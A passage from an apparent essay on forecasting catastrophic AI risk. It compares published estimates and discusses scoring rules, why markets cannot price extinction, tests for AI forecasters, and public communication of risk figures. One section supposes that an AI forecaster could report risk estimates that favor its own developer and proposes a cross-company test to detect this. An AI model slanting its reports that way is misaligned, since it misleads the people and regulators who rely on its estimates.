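| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | No date | 5% |
| AIRO, 2026 | Deaths of at least 10% of people | 2100 | 12.3% |
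| Worried group in the 22-person study | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |

Some of the variation arises because the estimates cover different events, but superforecasters and experts in the tournament answered the same question and still differed by a factor of eight.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good forecasting record does not make such estimates credible, because exaggerating the chance of rare events barely worsens a forecaster's score. If an event has a true chance of 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%, a hundred times too high, the expected Brier score worsens by about 0.0001, the same as for saying 71% when the true chance is 70%. They also argue that governments owe citizens a justification for burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, and that a number reasonable people can reject does not provide one. They prefer policies that are worthwhile even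 if the risk is negligible.

One reply is that nobody can avoid making a judgment. A government that does nothing about a danger is acting as if the chance were low, even if it never states a number. Scott Alexander had defended probabilities for one-off events in another 2024 essay, *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, arguing that they express beliefs clearly and that some people demonstrably use them well. But those people demonstrated their skill on questions whose answers later became known.

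Others argue from the stakes, since even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, applied to eight billion people, implies about 30 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies belief in God. They object that any invented probability could then justify almost any policy. Their objection is strongest against tiny numbers that nobody can defend, and weaker against some of the estimates above, which are as high as the risks that governments already plan for.

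*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. This could show which disasters an economy could absorb. But it would mostly estimate the cost of a disaster that is assumed to happen, so it would do little to answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, which is about how likely one is.

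Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes using short-term forecasts instead of forecasts for 2100. An outside agency would give AI forecasters read-only access to the code and research notes of every leading lab. The forecasters would estimate the chance of specific dangerous events over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if current plans went ahead, and high estimates would trigger regulation. Forecasts over such short periods would build up a track record, at least for the less rare events.

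Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no one should use an extinction estimate such as 3% or 0.38% in a cost-benefit calculation as if it were a measured accident rate. Their argument is weaker against narrower estimates, whose parts people can check, and it does not justify treating the chance of extinction as zero.

### Why markets cannot price extinction

On other questions, people can compare an opaque forecast with a market price, but the price in a market on human extinction would be meaningless. A contract that pays a dollar if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner, since nobody would be alive to collect. Traders who care about money would never buy it, however worried they were, so the price would stay near zero.

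A loan can partly replace a bet on human extinction. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity, in return for $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists in 2030. That is about 5.5% interest a year after inflation, a reasonable rate for an ordinary unsecured loan, so the terms are very weak evidence of how likely either of them thought extinction was.

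Disasters that people would survive cause a different difficulty, because long contracts tie up money. Take a contract on a catastrophe within five years whose true chance is 1%, and suppose savings accounts pay 4% a year. Someone who bets against the catastrophe will receive a dollar with 99% probability in five years, and that is worth only

0.99 / 1.04⁵ ≈ 81 cents

today. Betting against it therefore beats a savings account only if the catastrophe contract costs more than about 19 cents. A market could show a 15% chance of a 1% event, and nobody would have a financial reason to correct it. Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on the money traders have staked.

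Markets also need an observable result. If a contract covers the effects of a law that never passes, the exchange has to refund everyone, which Alexander gives as one reason such markets are rare. For distant questions, the institute's 2022 tournament rewarded people partly for predicting what other forecasters would say. That gives people a reason to answer now, but it can also reward them for repeating a shared mistake.

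### Tests that AI forecasters still need

AI forecasters can answer distant and conditional questions without these problems over payment. Wilson found that the best now perform about as well as professional forecasters in general tournaments, where events settle the questions within months. Their distant and conditional forecasts need separate tests.

Conditional forecasts are the easiest to test. AIRO already asks its models how the risk would change if AI advanced faster than expected. When each model assumed its own 75th-percentile forecast of capabilities, the estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. According to Alexander, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago. The institute expects results from a new test within months.

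Readers can check whether a model's risk estimates are consistent without waiting for the outcome. The overall estimate must equal the average of the model's estimates for the cases in which AI scores above and below its own median forecast, because each case has a 50% chance. A model that gives 0.47% overall and 0.60% for the upper half must therefore give 0.34% for the lower half. A model that fails this test has misunderstood the question, however good its record on other questions.

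Policymakers usually want to know what a policy would cause, and a conditional forecast can mislead them. Congress would be most likely to pass a strict AI licensing law after a frightening accident, so a forecaster could rightly give a higher chance of an AI catastrophe with the law than without it, even if the law made everyone safer. Alexander describes how an AI could forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in the policy. Researchers at the institute test this in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. Success in the game would be encouraging but limited evidence that the method works for real laws.

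AI forecasters also need a better record on AI itself. Like people, they underestimated the advance in mathematics, and an error about the speed of progress leads directly to an error in the estimate of risk. Researchers can score forecasts of AI progress every few months, and AIRO's forecast for March 2027 is a start.

Forecasts many years ahead are harder to check. When Open Philanthropy tried to score old forecasts made at least ten years ahead, it found that most were too vague, came without probabilities or had no simple rule to compare them with. One from 1964 expected "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which is too vague to score. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (Sempere, 2023) adds that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Tetlock's experts answered some precise questions up to 25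 years ahead, the last of which come due in 2026. Those questions aren't a fair test of language models, whose training data includes the outcomes. Researchers could instead ask AI forecasters the same kinds of questions 3, 12 and 36 months ahead and measure how quickly accuracy falls, although a three-year curve would still be a weak guide to accuracy at 25 years.

Very small probabilities need their own test, because a forecaster who is reliable at 30% may be unreliable at 0.5%. If 1,000 independent events each have a 0.5% chance, about five should happen, but anywhere from two to eight would be unremarkable. Even 1,000 events therefore could not reliably show whether the right forecast was 0.5% or 0.3%. Researchers would also have to find that many unrelated rare events.

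## How to present an AI risk estimate to the public

People can still learn from an estimate based on judgment if they know what it covers and where it came from. A laboratory may publish an estimate about its own product, a government may issue one as a warning, and a journalist may briefly repeat either. People can also ask a chatbot for an estimate, which is itself the kind of system they are asking about. Little research has tested how the public responds to such estimates.

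### What people do with a stated chance

The most direct test is a set of four small polls by AI Impacts, the group behind the large survey of AI researchers. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how about 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or take away most of its power, read one argument, and estimated it again. In the main poll, 65% kept their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it.

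The argument that experts take the danger seriously, with 5% as an example of their estimates, did worst of all. A reader of the post suggested that the 5% figure gave many people a reason to lower their own estimates, which averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. A campaigner who quotes the 5% to alarm people may therefore reassure them.

The polls were rough, and a dummy argument about AI and music production ranked among the most compelling. People gave lower probabilities when they picked from buttons that included "less than 1%" than when they typed a number or moved a slider. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports far higher answers from the audience at a Harvard event, with a median between 40% and 60%. But those people had chosen to attend, and the question asked about "unimpeded" AI development.

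Expert disagreement about AI risk is extreme, but almost nobody has tested how the public reacts to it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. In the paper's survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Their lack of knowledge may explain this, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to study its dangers. The nearest evidence on the public comes from the first AI Impacts poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument. Afterward, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same.

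News coverage of catastrophe raises concern about it. In three experiments, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed headlines about AI to some of their 10,800 participants. Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that these stories distracted people from present harms such as bias and job losses, as critics had feared, and people still rated the present harms as more likely.

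### When the forecaster is an AI

Some people may trust an estimate less if the publisher says it came from an AI. In a survey of over 6,000 British adults, about 80% said they would be confident making decisions with weather forecasts from physics-based models, compared with about 40% for AI forecasts (Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*). The AI forecasts were hypothetical, so respondents were comparing forecasts they already knew with ones they had to imagine.

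People also seem to give an AI less credit for a good track record than they give a person. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people the same sequences of eight successes and failures, attributed to an AI, a human forecaster or dice. People then decided whether to count on the next result being a success. A better record raised their confidence most for the human, less for the AI and least for the dice.

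Research on labels for AI-written text is less consistent. In an experiment with over 1,500 Americans, policy messages were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*). In a Chinese experiment with 433 people, AI labels lowered trust in true science posts and raised it in false ones (ScienceBlog, *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*).

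Human messengers have difficulties too. In surveys from 2023 to 2025, Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists, mainly because they feared the unintended consequences of AI research (ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*).

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same chance of an AI catastrophe attributed to different sources. The closest is an April 2026 experiment in which 635 Chinese adults read a warning about AI attributed to an AI, scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media or a science influencer. Zhang (2026) published the raw data in *Data for Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*

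### Why words alone fail

Officials often prefer words to percentages because a number can seem falsely precise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives each term a fixed probability range. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%.

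Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the IPCC's verbal probability scale on 223 volunteers. Each read 13 sentences from an IPCC report, some slightly altered, and gave the lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability the writers meant. The IPCC defines "very likely" as above 90%, but of 65 people who saw only the words, two gave a range entirely above that threshold. Another 67 people also saw the IPCC's table of definitions, which they could reopen with one click, and only four of them did so. That is a strict test, but the best estimates also strayed toward 50%.

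*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarizes a larger study that repeated the test with nearly 11,000 people in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", helped in every language. The share of people who understood the terms as intended rose from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Most people still misread them, so Budescu also recommends adjusting the range of probabilities each term covers to fit ordinary usage.

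Most estimates of catastrophe from AI are low, so the same bias would exaggerate them. This is how estimates for 2100 would translate, using the narrowest IPCC phrase that fits:

| Phrase | Estimates it would describe |
|---|---|
| Unlikely | AI models (12.3%), worried group in the 22-person study (20%) |
| Very unlikely | Expert panel (5%), AI experts in 2022 (3%) |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Superforecasters (0.38%), skeptics in the 22-person study (0.12%) |

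A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 20% would think the expert panel's estimate is four times as high as it is. The phrase also has more than one official meaning. According to *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), American intelligence agencies use it for 5% to 20%. An intelligence analyst would call a 12% risk "very unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it "unlikely".

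Specialists also use stronger words when the harm is severe. Ten of the 19 professional avalanche forecasters in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Some forecasters may regard even a 10% chance of an avalanche as high. An AI researcher who calls extinction "a real possibility" could mean 1% or 40%, and the audience can't know which unless the researcher gives a number.

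### When a warning prevents the harm

Suppose government scientists think criminals have a 20% chance of using AI to cut off a city's water within a year, or 5% if the utility installs a fix. They announce 20%, and the utility installs the fix. After 100 such episodes there have been about five attacks, and the scientists' average Brier score is

(5 × 0.8² + 95 × 0.2²) / 100 = 0.07

A skeptic who said 0% every time scores 0.05, which is better than the scientists' score. The scientists were right about the danger, but they look like alarmists because people acted on their warnings.

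They can avoid this by publishing both numbers, 20% if the utility does nothing by a stated date and 5% if it installs the fix. Scorers then count only the forecast whose condition came true. In the 100 episodes above, that is the 5% forecast, which scores 0.0475, slightly better than the skeptic.

A single unconditional number has a deeper problem, because publishing it changes the chance it describes. Suppose a published risk of p persuades the utility to act with probability 4p, so a 20% warning works 80% of the time. The actual chance of an attack is then

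0.20 − 0.15 × 4p = 0.20 − 0.6p

Announcing a 20% risk lowers the actual risk to 8%. The only announcement that matches the resulting risk is 12.5%, since 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.125. Forecasters who care only about their record should publish 12.5%, but more cities would then lose their water than if they had announced 20%. Publishing two estimates, the risk if people act on the warning and the risk if they don't, lets forecasters be accurate without making cities less safe.

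Conditional forecasts are hard to check, because if everyone heeds the warnings, nobody finds out whether 20% was right. Utilities that ignore a warning are a poor test, since they may have had good reason to feel safe. For modest harms, officials could install a fix in a random half of the utilities first and compare the two groups, but nobody could run that experiment on a global catastrophe.

Forecasters can still be scored on the parts of a prediction that a warning does not affect. After a Red Extreme Heat warning one June, the Met Office found that 96% of people in the area had heard of it and that 97% of those had acted on it. Their actions probably reduced the harm but did not change the temperature, so anyone could still check the heat forecast. The equivalent for AI is a forecast of what a model will be able to do when tested without safeguards.

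Some researchers already collect conditional estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome on the current path (TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*). The study reports that only five stayed above 10% if people adopted "pragmatic mitigations". Readers need both figures to see that the experts expected precautions to help. Scoring these forecasts would require an agreed test of whether the mitigations had happened.

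A forecast can also push people toward the outcome it predicts. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments in which people could give up a guaranteed reward, which made sense only if they believed a predictor had foreseen their choice. Without a predictor, 10.6% gave it up, compared with 26.7% with an AI predictor and 36.6% with a human expert. A confident forecast that rivals will soon build superhuman AI could likewise persuade a company to hurry.

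### When the source has a stake

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, observes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and finds it worrying that powerful companies control the systems that make them. A developer that publishes a risk estimate for its own product has an obvious reason to keep the number low, but it may also have reasons to make it high. Critics cited by Hoes and Gilardi argue that talk of extinction helps technology companies by drawing attention away from harms they are causing now.

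Nonprofits have commitments too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the AI Impacts survey partly for its ties to effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI with nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity. Readers therefore cannot correct for a forecaster's commitments by adjusting every estimate by the same amount.

The easiest remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a web page that compares public figures' estimates, marks everyone who builds or funds AI. Researchers can go further and report the forecasts of people with a stake in AI separately. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reported separate results for AI company employees, academic economists, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median forecast in all five groups was that the American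 economy would grow 2.5% a year, so the employees' stake made no visible difference on that question.

A developer should also disclose who chose the event and the deadline, and whether it could have stopped publication. Publishing on a fixed schedule prevents it from releasing only the flattering results. An outside evaluator is a stronger check if it has access to the developer's systems and can publish without the developer's approval. Even then, the public may not see all the evidence. METR, for example, left some out of the public version of its November report on Anthropic.

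When an AI forecaster judges systems like itself, the bias could come from its training. Its developer may have taught it to speak reassuringly about AI, or it may have absorbed the fears of the many people who write about AI risk. Researchers could look for one kind of favoritism without knowing the true risk. They would ask models from companies A and B for the chance that each company's systems cause a specified accident next year:

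| | Accident at company A | Accident at company B |
|---|---|---|
| A's model, if it favors its maker | 1% | 2% |
| B's model, if it favors its maker | 2% | 1% |

Here each model gives its own maker the lower risk estimate, so they cannot both be right. If both estimated the risk at 1% for company A and 2% for company B, there would be no sign of favoritism.

This test would miss a bias that all AI systems share. To find one, researchers could score AI and human forecasters on the same questions about AI accidents and about unrelated accidents, such as power cuts. If the AI forecasters did as well as people on the unrelated accidents but kept underestimating AI accidents, readers should give less weight to their estimates of larger AI risks.

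### Rewriting "an AI model puts the risk at 12%"

That sentence is a fair shorthand for a forecast described earlier, the Automated AI Risk Outlook of September 2026. It leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to judge the number. A fuller version could read:

> Four AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave a median chance of 12% that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. For 2050 the median was 6%, and individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. These figures allow for whatever precautions people take. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the questions on September 10, 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have a stake in how the public sees this risk. The best AI systems forecast events a few months away about as well as professionals do, but nobody has a track record of forecasting catastrophes, and AI forecasters have underestimated recent progress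 in AI. The median human expert puts the same risk at 5%. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of human extinction, a less likely event. The models expect the best AI system to score 176 on an index of abilities by March 10, 2027, and a score far above or below that would be a reason to raise or lower the estimate.

The most important detail to add to a risk estimate is the period it covers. The same models' estimates ranged from 0.01% for the next 12 months to 12.3% by 2100, and a journalist could accurately have reported either as "the risk".

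The event matters nearly as much. The experts in the Delphi study gave every one of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five of them more than 10%, even with mitigations. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above

1 − 0.9⁵ × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 78%

The list includes inequality and environmental harm, so "catastrophic" there presumably covers much more than mass death. A headline that put that figure beside the 12% would compare different things.

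A range also needs an explanation. The 1.5% and 7.5% are the lowest and highest estimates from four models, and the truth could easily lie outside them. Raftery describes how scientists advising on whaling quotas ran their model with high, central and low assumptions and mistakenly treated the spread of results as a rough prediction interval. Their committee rejected the method in 1991 because the spread had no meaning as a probability.

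Showing rival estimates takes little space and reveals disagreement that a median hides. The phrase "experts say" can also hide much of that disagreement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Delphi experts each chose the three risks that worried them most, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of lists.

The sentence about March 2027 gives readers something to check. Fairly fast progress would raise the models' median chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2030 from 0.47% to about 0.67%, according to their conditional forecasts.

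### Whether anyone will read it

The rewritten version is more than twenty times as long as the original, and most people will not finish it. Raftery notes that adding even a range to a single best forecast triples the mental effort needed to understand it. Some campaigners would drop the number. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children were the most effective. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and struggle with dangers they have never experienced.

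They were measuring what moves people to demand regulation, which is a campaigner's question. Somebody who asks how likely a catastrophe is should get an answer to that, however poorly it mobilizes them. But the objection about length is sound, and the remedy is to write two versions. The short one might be:

> Four AI models made by Anthropic and OpenAI estimate a 12% chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while human experts estimate 5%. Nobody has a track record of forecasting events like this.

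The short version keeps the event, the date, the source, a rival estimate and the lack of a track record, because readers may not look these up. Volunteers who had the IPCC's definitions one click away did hardly better than those who had none. The range, the companies' stake and the signs to watch for can go in the long version.

People also want different amounts of detail. Raftery distinguishes between users who need only a general sense of the uncertainty, those who want to limit the chance of a bad outcome, and the few who will put the probabilities into a calculation. The short version is enough for most of the first group, but a legislator or an insurer needs the long one, with the conditional figures.

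A chatbot can give a short version of the estimate first and expand on it if asked. It should say which company built it and quote outside estimates beside any of its own. It should also give the same number to a worried user and a skeptical one, since people tend to give high ratings to an adviser who agrees with them.

Some publishers could make the long version interactive and ask readers for their own estimate first. Harford argues that working through a forecast is valuable in itself and cites research in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarization.

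Publishers can test their wording before release by showing each version to a few hundred people and asking them what the event is, by when it might happen, how likely it is and who made the estimate. If many readers of the short version think that 12% is the chance of human extinction, or that it applies to next year, the publisher should rewrite that version.
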